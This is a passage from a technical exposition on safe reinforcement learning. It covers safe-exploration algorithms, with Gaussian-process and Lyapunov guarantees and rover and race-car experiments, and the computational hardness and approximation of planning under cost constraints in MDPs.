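3. It tests each state for safety. A state $s$ passes if some state $s'$ in the current safe set satisfies $l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between them. This is the Lipschitz calculation above, with the most pessimistic plausible value in place of the measured one.
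4. It adds a state that has passed only if it can reach the state in one step from the safe set and can get back through other states that have passed.
5. It chooses where to measure next. It considers only states in the safe set where a result as high as $u(s)$ would certify something new, picks the one with the widest interval, and takes the shortest safe path there.

The loop ends when no such state is left or when all their intervals are narrower than a chosen precision ε. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it has also found every state that any method could certify from the same start at precision ε.

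The guarantee requires very wide confidence intervals. The theorem sets

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t\,\log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ limits how irregular the safety function can be, as measured by the kernel, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can provide. If δ is 5% and $\gamma_t$ is 1, the second term already exceeds 8,000 at the first measurement, and the interval extends about 90 standard deviations in each direction. An agent with intervals this wide would certify very little.

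For their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, aiming for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. The difference matters in long runs because an independent 0.1% risk of failure in each of 525 iterations would give about a 41% chance of at least one failure. They simulated a rover on a model of real Martian terrain, 120 by 70 metres, with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety threshold at 25 degrees. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and attempted no unsafe slope.

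Turchetta and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. Without the return test, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety test, it crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action. A version that simply measured the most uncertain safe transition stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area. These comparisons support the design of the loop but do not test the theorem. Besides lowering β, the researchers based the safety test on the Gaussian process alone, without the Lipschitz constant, and had to tune the process's settings to get both safety and useful exploration.

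### Mapping only as much as the task needs

SafeMDP maps the safe region but ignores reward. SNO-MDP, the algorithm introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020), first expands the safe set as SafeMDP does, while a second Gaussian process estimates the reward. It then searches for the best policy inside the region certified as safe. Wachi and Sui prove that after a finite number of steps this policy is close to the best one available in the region the agent can safely reach.

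Complete mapping wastes time if the best rewards are already inside the certified region. SNO-MDP can therefore keep a second, optimistic set of states that might still be safe, which it finds by using $u$ instead of $l$ in the safety test. It then plans with a bias towards leaving the certified region, by counting rewards inside at the low end of their confidence intervals and rewards in the possibly safe states outside at the high end. If the best plan still stays inside, further expansion is not worthwhile and the agent stops mapping. A more practical version also weights each uncertain state by its probability of being safe, but loses the guarantee of near-optimal reward. Neither version affects safety, because the agent still enters only certified states.

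On a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain, Wachi and Sui compared the reward each method collected with that of an agent that knew all rewards and dangers from the start.

| Method | Share of the informed agent's reward |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |
| SNO-MDP, complete mapping | 0.49 |
| SNO-MDP, early stopping | 0.78 |
| SNO-MDP, practical early stopping | 0.81 |

No method took an unsafe action. That result was observed on this terrain and does not follow from Wachi and Sui's theorem, because they fixed β at 2. Early stopping removed more than half of SNO-MDP's shortfall, so most of the shortfall came from mapping ground the agent did not need.

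### Why some safe regions stay unexplored

The return test is harder when actions have random outcomes. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) considers an agent that knows which actions are immediately dangerous but not where its actions lead. The harm may come later, as when a tightrope walker has lost balance but not yet fallen. The regularity assumption here is a list of analogies, given by the designer, of which actions in which states have similar effects. The agent can then learn on a practice rope near the ground what would happen on the high one.

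Roderick and colleagues count an action as safe only if some policy can bring the agent back from it to the starting set $Z_0$:

$$\Pr\big(\text{the agent reaches } Z_0 \text{ and takes no dangerous action on the way}\big)=1 .$$

Because the probability has to be exactly 1, the agent must know every outcome each action on the way back could have, including rare ones. Roderick and colleagues assume that every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ, a known value. Without such a minimum, no finite amount of data could rule out a rare fatal outcome. Even with it, in an environment of 100 states with τ at 5%, their statistical bound requires about 231,000 trials of an action, or of a perfect analogue, for the agent to be 95% confident that it has identified all the action's outcomes.

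The return requirement excludes some regions that are safe. Suppose the agent could jump down into a safe valley but has not established a safe way out. If there is no safe way out, staying in the valley is the best it could do from there. If there is one, the agent may never be able to confirm that it is safe, because nothing in the valley may resemble the route, and it could then stay forever in a place with little reward. To tell these cases apart, the agent would have to examine every possible return route before jumping. Roderick and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings, so their agent enters neither kind of valley. They also compare it only with the best policy that stays in the returnable region, so any reward it misses in such valleys does not count as a loss.

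SafeMDP can similarly leave a state unvisited even though it has passed the safety test, because every route to it crosses states that have not. Exploring the safe set further may never certify those states, for instance if they really are unsafe. The agent would then need a different route or a new way to cross them.

Roderick and colleagues tested their method in a grid world and a simple platform game. It never reached an unsafe state, and neither did the other methods they restricted to the certified set. Three standard exploration methods without the restriction reached between 83 and 5,016 unsafe states on average, even though they could use the same analogies.

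### Falling back on a known safe policy

Many systems, such as drones and cars, have continuous states that an agent cannot list one by one. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended safe exploration to such systems in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They used a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as a system settles towards rest, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If the function falls throughout a region under every plausible model, the policy brings the system back from anywhere in that region, so the agent can explore there without searching for individual return paths. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out that the method needs someone to reset the system at every time step, and that it computes the safe set on a grid over the state space, which becomes impractical in high dimensions.

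Wendl and colleagues start from a different kind of prior knowledge, a known safe policy. It may perform poorly, and it can come from a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent try something else as long as it could still switch to the known policy and stay within the cost limit $b$. Leaving out discounting, it allows an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ if

$$C_{t-1}+\hat Q(s_t,a_t) < b,$$

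where $C_{t-1}$ is the cost so far. $\hat Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the known policy for the rest of the run. It consists of the cost that a learned model predicts plus a penalty for the model's uncertainty. Suppose that the limit is 25, the cost so far is 12, the predicted future cost is 7 and the penalty is 9. The total is 28, so the agent switches to the known policy. Once more data have reduced the penalty to 4, the total is 23 and the agent may take the same action. This makes the rule a kind of action filter, and it becomes less conservative as the model improves.

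The agent practises in its learned model, where a simulated run ends whenever the rule would trigger the switch to the known policy. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the known policy would have earned from that point, so it learns to avoid the switch only when doing so earns more reward. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that reduce the penalty.

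Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The total shortfall in reward over $N$ episodes grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$ times a factor for the complexity of the environment. Earlier methods with a separate exploration phase could guarantee good performance only at the end. The proof assumes normally distributed random disturbances, known Lipschitz constants, and a known limit on how irregular the dynamics are. The known policy must satisfy the constraint under every model that the initial information leaves plausible, which is a much stricter requirement than having worked well in a few trials.

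In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the starting policy with inaccurate dynamics and let SOOPER continue learning with the correct ones. It stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks and performed at least as well as every other method that did. They then trained a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, using a starting policy from a physics-based simulator. Over five repetitions, the car roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and kept its measured cost within the limit throughout.

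This is good evidence that the method works on a real machine, but the theorem does not fully cover the experiment. The implementation measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, and networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. The theorem also limits only the expected cost, not the cost of each run.

### Checking a policy against many possible models

A single pessimistic penalty can make the agent more cautious than it needs to be. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose drawing $M$ complete models of the environment from a Gaussian process and accepting a policy only if it is safe in all of them. For each sampled model $f^m$, the expected cost $J_c$ must satisfy

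$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le b-\Delta_\zeta .$$

With enough samples, at least one is probably within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. A policy that is safe in every sample is safe in that one too, and the amount $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the remaining difference between that sample and the true dynamics. As the algorithm collects data, it clips each sample to the range that is still plausible, so the check becomes less conservative.

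The number of samples that guarantees a close one is

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-d\,(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)},$$

where $d$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far the true dynamics can depart from the prior model, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the required closeness ζ shrinks. With δ at 5%, $B=2$ and $\phi=1$, one state variable requires 59 samples, but four require about 488,000. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. A practical implementation with fewer samples no longer has the guarantee.

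The reduction in the limit can also be severe. It equals $\zeta\sqrt{d}\,T^2C_{\max}/\sigma_w$ for a model error of $\zeta$, $d$ state variables, runs of $T$ steps, a maximum cost of $C_{\max}$ per step and disturbances of standard deviation $\sigma_w$. With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a model error of only 0.0001 lowers the limit by 20, so an agent with a limit of 25 has to plan for a limit of 5.

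The safety proof assumes normally distributed disturbances, a valid prior model with a known $B$, and at least one policy that stays below the limit by a fixed margin greater than $\Delta_\zeta$ under every initially plausible model. Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Two further conditions on the smoothness and complexity of the models ensure that exploration ends after finitely many episodes with a nearly optimal policy.

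This approach treats exploration as a constraint by requiring each policy to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets this requirement, the agent doesn't need to deviate from it to explore. When no safe policy meets the requirement, the agent has little left to learn and stops exploring.

"Nearly optimal" applies only to policies that the agent could reach from its initial safe policies through gradual changes, staying safe with some margin throughout. For example, a car that knows how to pass an obstacle on the left may never discover a faster route on the right, because gradually shifting its path to the right would at some point take it through the obstacle. This is the same limitation as the unvisited valley, but for policies instead of places.

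In two simulated balancing tasks with Gaussian-process models, the method stayed within the cost limit in every episode over five repetitions. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues also trained a race car, starting from recorded real-world runs and using neural networks instead of a Gaussian process. Over three repetitions, the car improved on its starting policy and remained safe, while a version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs, measured as kinetic energy lost in collisions with the obstacle.

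Both 2026 methods rely on a reset to a starting position after each episode. The papers leave open the problem of learning without resets, where traps matter most.

### What each assumption provides and costs

| Assumption | What it makes possible | How a designer could check it | Conservatism it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A starting safe set | A safe first action and a place to return to | Inspect it before learning begins | A badly placed set can leave much of the environment out of reach |
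| A Lipschitz constant | Certifying states before visiting them | Derive it from physical limits, and compare it with the steepest change in survey data | The steepest place determines the step size everywhere |
| A Gaussian process with a suitable kernel | Using noisy measurements to judge other states | Count how often new measurements fall outside the predicted intervals | A guarantee for the whole run requires very wide intervals |
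| A certain way back | Avoiding traps | Confirm every possible outcome along the route | Safe regions without a confirmed return route stay unvisited |
| A known safe policy | Trying new actions with a fallback | Run it repeatedly under the conditions in which the agent will learn | The agent switches to it too early while its model is uncertain |
| Sampled models, one of them close to the truth | Checking finitely many models instead of infinitely many | Compare the costs of real runs with the models' predictions | The reduced limit excludes policies that are in fact safe |

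Checks based on data test the assumption only inside the safe set, where the agent collects its measurements, but the agent relies on the assumption just outside. A Gaussian process can correctly predict every new measurement on a plain and still be wrong about a crater at the plain's edge. It is therefore better to base the constants on knowledge that does not come from the agent's own exploration, such as a satellite map or a physical limit on how quickly a temperature can rise, than on a good fit to the agent's data.

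## Why constraints make a good policy harder to compute

Even an agent that already knows every transition probability, reward and cost still has to compute a policy. Without a cost limit, this is a routine calculation, but with some limits, no known method solves the problem quickly in every case.

### Planning backwards from the end

An agent without a cost limit can start its plan at the last step, where the best action in each state is the one with the highest reward. One step earlier, it adds to each action's reward the average value of the states the action can lead to, and picks the action with the highest sum. It repeats this back to the first step. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the calculation takes about $HS^2A$ operations, or 2 million for 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps. Comparing all the policies one by one would be infeasible, because their number has more than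 3,000 digits.

The backward pass works because the best course from a state onwards depends neither on how the agent got there nor on what it would do elsewhere. A shared cost limit breaks both conditions. Which actions the agent can still take depends on how much of the limit it has already used, and decisions that never occur in the same run can affect each other. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent down one of two roads, and on either road it can accept a cost of 10 in return for a reward. An expected-cost limit of 5 allows it to do so on one road but not on both, so the best choice on each road depends on the plan for the other. As McMahan (2024) explains in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, a single backward pass can't solve the problem because of these circular dependencies.

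### Linear programming for average costs

An expected-cost constraint allows a different method, which settles all the decisions together. Let $x_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. These probabilities are the unknowns, and the problem is

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{t,s,a} x_t(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t,s,a} x_t(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le b$$

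together with one equation for each state and step,

$$\sum_{a} x_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_t(s,a),$$

which makes the probability of being in $s'$ equal to the probability of arriving there. (At the first step, the probabilities must match the known starting state.) Every formula here is a sum of unknowns multiplied by known numbers, so this is a linear program. Standard methods solve linear programs in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The example with 100 states has 20,000 unknowns and 5,000 equations, and the cost limit adds one more line.

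The solution also gives the policy. If it assigns probability 0.03 to being at a junction and braking, and 0.01 to being there and swerving, the agent should brake at that junction three times out of four. Policies found this way may have to randomise, but *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. With one constraint, the agent therefore has to randomise in at most one state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* similarly shows that for costs averaged over the long run, an agent with $K$ constraints never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states.

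### A budget that works like a knapsack

Even one random choice in a policy can be undesirable, as in McMahan's example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A designer may therefore want a deterministic policy, which always does the same thing in the same situation, or may want the limit to hold in every run. Either requirement makes the problem NP-hard.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems are NP-hard, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for any of them. If that is right, no method is fast in the worst case, but one may still be fast on most of the instances that people meet in practice.

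In a small example, an agent goes through three steps and can either act or do nothing at each one. Acting brings a reward of 6 at a cost of 4 in the first step, 5 at a cost of 3 in the second, and 4 at a cost of 3 in the third. The total cost must not exceed 6.

| Steps in which the agent acts | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 6 | 4 |
| Second and third | 9 | 6 |
| First and third | 10 | 7 |
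| First and second | 11 | 7 |
| All three | 15 | 10 |

If the agent may never exceed the cost limit, its best policy is to act in the second and third steps, which earns 9. If only its expected cost must stay within the limit, it can earn 9.5 on average by always acting in the second step, which has the highest reward per unit of cost, and acting in the first step with probability 75%. Its average cost is then 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6, which is exactly the limit, but it incurs a cost of 7 in 75% of runs.

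The averaged problem is easy because the agent can rank the steps by reward per unit of cost and toss a coin to use up, on average, exactly what is left of the limit. This ranking fails under a hard limit, where the best solution leaves out the first step, which ranks second, and includes the third, which ranks last. No fixed penalty on cost leads to this solution either. With a penalty of λ per unit, acting is worthwhile in the third step only if λ is at most 4/3, and in the first step whenever λ is below 3/2, so any penalty low enough for the agent to act in the third step also makes it act in the first.

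This is the knapsack problem, in which a hiker chooses the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Three items have eight combinations, and each further item doubles the number, so 50 items have about $10^{15}$. McMahan and Zhu use this correspondence to prove that planning under an anytime constraint is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a proposed solution is quick to check. This holds even when nothing in the environment is random and there are only one state, two actions, and fixed whole-number costs and rewards.

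Randomising can help the agent when a constraint applies to an average, but not under an anytime constraint. There, every action that the agent takes with positive probability must be safe by itself, so the agent loses nothing by always choosing the best of these actions.

### Deterministic policies under an average limit

The knapsack example also shows why an expected-cost constraint is hard for deterministic policies. A deterministic policy in the example has the same cost in every run, so its expected cost equals its actual cost and the best reward is again 9.

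The first proof of this hardness, in Feinberg's *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000), used a different problem. It showed that finding the best deterministic policy for a discounted problem with constraints includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a traveller can visit every town on a map exactly once and return to the start. With four towns, a deterministic policy picks one road out of each town, so the traveller comes home every two, three or four steps, or never. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, the discounted number of visits home, counting the start, is about 5.26, 3.69, 2.91 or 1, respectively. Requiring this number to be 2.91 therefore forces a full tour. A traveller who randomises can reach the same average by sometimes coming home early and sometimes not at all, which is why the linear program does not solve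 the touring problem.

Requiring the agent to complete a task also makes a good policy harder to compute. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, study an agent that must reach a target with the highest possible probability while keeping its discounted cost low. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a deterministic policy based only on the current state can achieve that probability while keeping the cost below a given limit.

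If the agent may randomise, a best policy may not exist. In an example from Savas and colleagues, an agent that must eventually reach a target can wait at no cost or move there at a cost of 1. Later costs count for less, so the agent gains by delaying. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving with probability 10% at each step has an expected cost of about 0.53, while moving with probability 0.1% has an expected cost of about 0.01. Reducing the probability further always lowers the expected cost, but if it reaches zero, the agent never arrives. Savas and colleagues show how to efficiently compute a policy whose expected cost is as close as desired to the unattainable minimum, but the agent in their example would then meet its requirement while putting off the task for a very long time.

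### Keeping track of the running total

An agent with an anytime constraint has to remember its total cost so far. Suppose its limit is 1, its first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it can earn 100 in the second step at a cost of 1. An agent that doesn't remember the first cost always has to decline the 100 and earns nothing, while one that does can accept whenever the first cost was 0 and earns 50 on average.

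McMahan and Zhu therefore treat the pair of state and running total as a larger state. They list the pairs forwards from the start, leaving out every action that could take the total over the limit. In the knapsack example, the agent enters the third step with a total of 0, 3 or 4, since 4 + 3 would exceed the limit. The ordinary backward pass then works on the enlarged problem. In the third step, the agent can still earn 4 if its total is 0 or 3, and nothing if it is 4. Entering the second step is therefore worth 9 with a total of 0 and nothing with a total of 4, so the agent's best choice in the first step is to do nothing.

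The method is fast when there are few possible totals. Whole-number costs and a limit of 6 allow only seven totals, from 0 to 6, however many steps there are. If the costs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination has a different total, and 50 steps again give about $10^{15}$. McMahan and Zhu bound the number of totals at any step by

$$D\le H^{d}\,2^{(k+1)d},$$

where $d$ is the number of constraints and $k$ is the number of binary digits needed to write the costs. With 50 steps and 10 binary digits, the bound is about 100,000 for one constraint and 10 billion for two. The hard cases are therefore those with very precise costs or several constraints. In a test with costs drawn at random between 0 and 1, the exact method already needed about a minute for 15 steps.

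The same enlargement works for an agent that has to learn the probabilities, but McMahan and Zhu leave open how it could learn them without ever exceeding the limit.

### When it is hard to find any acceptable policy

With one anytime constraint, an agent can quickly find out whether an acceptable policy exists. It ignores the reward, computes the policy with the lowest worst-case total by a backward pass, and compares that total with the limit. McMahan and Zhu prove that with two constraints, deciding whether an acceptable policy exists is NP-hard. So no fast method can guarantee an acceptable policy with, say, half the best possible reward, because it would have to find an acceptable policy to do so.

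A robot with two batteries shows why a second constraint matters so much. Each battery has a capacity of 6, and the robot has five jobs that need 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 units of energy. Each job has to run on a single battery. If the robot always uses the fuller battery, it puts one larger job and one smaller job on each, which leaves 1 unit in both when the last job needs 2. All five jobs would have fit if it had put both larger jobs on the same battery. The robot made the mistake at the second job, but the mistake became visible only at the fifth. When there are many jobs of very different sizes, no known method quickly avoids all such mistakes.

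Finding any deterministic policy that satisfies even one chance constraint is NP-hard, according to earlier work by Xu and Mannor reported in McMahan's 2024 paper. The agent has to choose which unlucky outcomes to let fail, and their combined probability must stay within the tolerated probability of failure, just as items packed in a bag must fit the space available.

### Trading a little accuracy for a fast calculation

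The usual response to NP-hardness is to accept a small error. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/H$, which reduces the number of possible totals. Each rounding loses at most $\varepsilon/H$, so over $H$ steps the true total exceeds the rounded total by at most $\varepsilon$. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that respects the limit, but its cost may exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$. In tests with 100 steps, the calculation took about 2 seconds when the cost could exceed the limit by 10%, and less than a thousandth of a second when it could reach twice the limit.

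The calculation takes polynomial time only if no single step can have a cost vastly larger than the limit or the size of the problem. McMahan and Zhu prove that some such condition is necessary. In their driving example, the condition is mild because it requires only that a car cannot burn far more than a full tank on one road.

A designer who cannot let the cost exceed the limit at all can run the same calculation with the limit reduced by ε. This keeps the true cost within the original limit, but the reward may fall sharply. In the knapsack example, lowering the limit from 6 to 5.999 rules out acting in both the second and third steps, and the best reward drops from 9 to 6. McMahan and Zhu found no such drop in their tests. Even in the worst of ten random trials for each number of steps, the strict version earned nearly as much as the version that could exceed the limit. These results are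 encouraging for typical problems, since random costs rarely fit the limit exactly as they do in the worst cases, but they don't guarantee that a particular problem will avoid the drop.

McMahan's 2024 algorithm avoids the excess by rounding the rewards instead. It reverses the problem and looks for the lowest cost at which the agent can earn a given amount. Each state comes with a demand $v$, the reward that the agent must still collect on average. The agent picks an action $a$ and passes a new demand $v_{s'}$ to each possible next state $s'$, so that

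$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\ \ge\ v .$$

If a fair coin toss leads to two roads and the demand is 5, the agent can require 5 on each road, or 10 on one and nothing on the other. Once it fixes these demands, it can plan each road separately, which removes the circular dependence between them. Dividing a demand among the next states is itself a knapsack problem, which the algorithm solves approximately by considering the states one at a time and rounding after each.

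The algorithm produces a deterministic policy that respects the limit exactly and earns within ε of the best possible reward. It works for expected-cost, almost-sure and anytime constraints, and it settled a question open for nearly 25 years. The rewards must not be extremely large if ε is an absolute error, or negative if ε is a percentage. McMahan shows that these conditions are unavoidable. A more serious restriction is that the algorithm handles only one constraint, which cannot be a chance constraint.

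Polynomial time can also be long. The bound for this algorithm grows as $H^7S^5A/\varepsilon^3$, so doubling the number of steps $H$ multiplies it by 128, and halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 8. McMahan describes a faster variant, but the theorem mainly shows that the running time does not grow exponentially, and large problems may still be impractical to solve.

### Several constraints of different kinds

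*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extended the approach to chance constraints, to several constraints, and to mixtures such as an average limit on energy use with a hard limit on fuel. In each state, the agent now divides its allowance for the remaining cost among the possible next states, instead of passing on reward demands. The resulting policy reaches the best possible reward, but it may exceed every limit by ε because the algorithm rounds the allowances.

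For a chance constraint, the excess affects both the limit and the probability. A requirement that the cost exceed $b$ with probability at most δ becomes

$$\Pr(C>b+\varepsilon)\le\delta+\varepsilon .$$

If the tolerated failure rate δ and the approximation error ε are both 1%, the agent may fail twice as often as the designer intended. If δ is 0.1%, a sensible ε might be 0.01%. Running time grows at least as $1/\varepsilon^3$, so this precision alone multiplies it by a factor of $10^{12}$. The approximation is therefore least practical for the small failure probabilities that matter most in safety.

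Each additional constraint also raises the exponents in the bound on computing time. The bound contains $H^{6m+1}S^{4m+2}/\varepsilon^{3m}$ for $m$ constraints, so the exponent of $H$ is 7 for one constraint, 13 for two and 19 for three. McMahan proves that the problem becomes NP-hard again if the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, for example because each machine in a factory has its own limit. This holds even when the policy may exceed the limits by ε.

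For very large problems, McMahan suggests learning how to divide the allowance instead of computing the division. In a small comparison on knapsack problems, the learned version was the fastest but exceeded the limit the most. A textbook algorithm designed only for knapsack problems was the slowest and never exceeded the limit.

### Limits on what is still to come

An expected-cost constraint averages over runs, so it can hold even when an unlucky start leaves the agent with an unacceptable expected future cost. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) instead require that after every history $h$ that can occur, the expected discounted cost from then on is at most a threshold $\theta(s)$ for the current state $s$. A robot entering a crowded room would then have to keep its expected future collisions low, even if the expected number of collisions for the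 whole trip was low when it set out.

Under this requirement, a policy may need to remember earlier states. In an ordinary CMDP with discounted costs, a stationary policy, which uses only the current state, is good enough, but Gan and Mandal give an example in which it earns nothing. The agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, then moves to $s_3$. There it can take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or do nothing. The expected future cost can be at most 0 from $s_1$ and at most 1 from the other two states. A stationary policy can never take the action in $s_3$, because that would raise the expected future cost from $s_1$ above 0, so its value is 0. An agent that remembers where it started can take the action only after $s_2$. With a discount factor of γ, its value is γ/2, or 0.45 if γ is 0.9.

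Gan and Mandal prove that finding the best stationary policy, which one might prefer for its simplicity, is NP-hard, even approximately and even if the policy may slightly exceed the thresholds. Their proof uses 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one must find truth values that satisfy every clause in a list. A clause might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In their construction, the agent starts at a random clause, picks one of its three statements and moves to a state that represents the variable in that statement. Its action there sets the variable to true or false. A stationary policy must act the same way whichever clause the agent came from, so it earns the full reward only if a single set of truth values satisfies every clause. An agent with a memory can treat a variable as true for one clause and false for another, which makes the puzzle easy.

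The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of a run, but Gan and Mandal plan with memory without listing them. For each state, they compute the set of all pairs of future reward and future cost that an acceptable policy could achieve from there. They start with a square large enough to contain every possible pair, then repeatedly remove those that no choice of action and pairs for the next states can produce within the threshold. While acting, the agent keeps one pair as its target and replaces it after each step with one for the new state, so two numbers summarise the whole history.

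To make the calculation finite, they place the pairs on a grid. For a fixed discount factor γ, they can find a policy that earns within ε of the best reward and exceeds each threshold by at most δ, in time polynomial in the size of the problem, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the grid grows from about 16 million points per state when γ is 0.9 to about 160 billion when γ is 0.99. Each further type of cost adds a dimension to the grid. Gan and Mandal's program avoids checking every point, but the case they report has only 4 states and 5 actions.

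### Planning a safe way home

An exploring agent has to plan with an incomplete model, which adds a computational difficulty. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) consider an agent that assigns a probability to each possible version of its environment. Its operator may recall it at any time, and it must then be able to get home with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level. They prove that deciding whether some policy meets this requirement is NP-hard.

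The proof also uses 3-SAT. To get home, the agent must pass through a chain of clauses. Each clause has three passages, and a passage is open only if the statement it represents is true. The agent considers all truth values equally likely. It has some chance of getting home only if at least one set of truth values satisfies every clause, so working out whether that chance is above zero means solving the 3-SAT problem. The agent already knows its own uncertainty exactly, so it needs more computing power rather than more data. The problem is hard because one unknown fact can open or close several passages. A designer cannot simply assume that such links don't exist, because they also allow an agent to judge a place before going there.

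Planning with the average of all the possible environments is a shortcut that can go badly wrong. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average environment, each attempt to pass succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

Moldovan and Abbeel keep the average environment but subtract a penalty for uncertainty. For a passage that is open with probability $p$, the penalty is $2p(1-p)$ per attempt. They prove that the result is never higher than the true probability of getting home, so every policy that passes the test is safe at the chosen level. However, the test is conservative. For a passage that is open with probability 99%, the penalty is about 2%, twice the actual risk.

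This change splits the problem into two that are easy to solve. The agent first computes the best way home from every state, which is an ordinary MDP. It then finds the most informative exploration policy whose average chance of getting home is high enough. This is a CMDP with an expected-cost constraint, so it can be solved as a linear program. The agent repeats both calculations after each step, using the new information.

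The method was tested in a simulation of a rover on 2 square kilometres of Martian terrain, mapped from satellite data. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could drive into many craters but not out again. The table gives the reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) after 15,000 steps, and the average planning time per step.

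| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No safety requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the uncorrected average environment did as badly, even at a nominal safety level of 98%. The requirement therefore increased how much the rover learned, although a looser one increased it more. The requirement also made planning about three to seven times slower. At 5.9 seconds per step, 15,000 steps take roughly a day of computing. A safety level of 100% was impossible on this terrain. The results come from one simulated area, so they are weak evidence of how much caution the penalty adds elsewhere.

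### Which constraints are expensive

| Requirement in a known environment | Computing the best policy exactly | Accepting a small error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, randomised policy | Polynomial time | Not needed |
| Never entering a dangerous state | Polynomial time | Not needed |
| Expected cost, deterministic policy | NP-hard | Polynomial time; one limit can hold exactly |
| One anytime or almost-sure constraint | NP-hard, but fast if few totals are possible | Polynomial time; the limit can hold exactly |
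| One chance constraint | NP-hard | Polynomial time if the policy may exceed the limit and the failure probability slightly |
| A few hard constraints | NP-hard even to find an acceptable policy | Polynomial time if the policy may exceed the limits slightly |
| A number of constraints that grows with the problem | NP-hard | Still NP-hard |
| Limit on future cost after every history | Stationary policies: NP-hard | Polynomial time for policies with memory and a fixed discount factor |

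A policy is easiest to compute when the designer can express each requirement as an average over the agent's states and actions. This includes requiring the agent to avoid dangerous states altogether, because limiting an average to zero is as strict as a hard constraint. Computing a policy is harder when the agent has to fit separate costs together exactly, and much harder when several such requirements must hold at once.

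A designer therefore has some control over the difficulty. Measuring costs in coarse units keeps the number of possible totals small, and rounding them up instead of down keeps the policy within the limit but sacrifices some reward. Combining several harms into one cost avoids the difficulty of finding any acceptable policy, but the policy can then cause more of one harm by causing less of another. All of these calculations also assume that there are few enough states to go through one by one, and a robot with a camera has too many.

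## How much more data a strict constraint requires

The planning methods described so far start from known transition probabilities. In an unknown environment, the agent has to estimate these from episodes, each a run of $H$ steps from a fixed starting state. The agent's sample complexity is the number of episodes after which it returns, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best.

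In an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, a learner without a cost limit needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples this number, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations.

### Two standards for the returned policy

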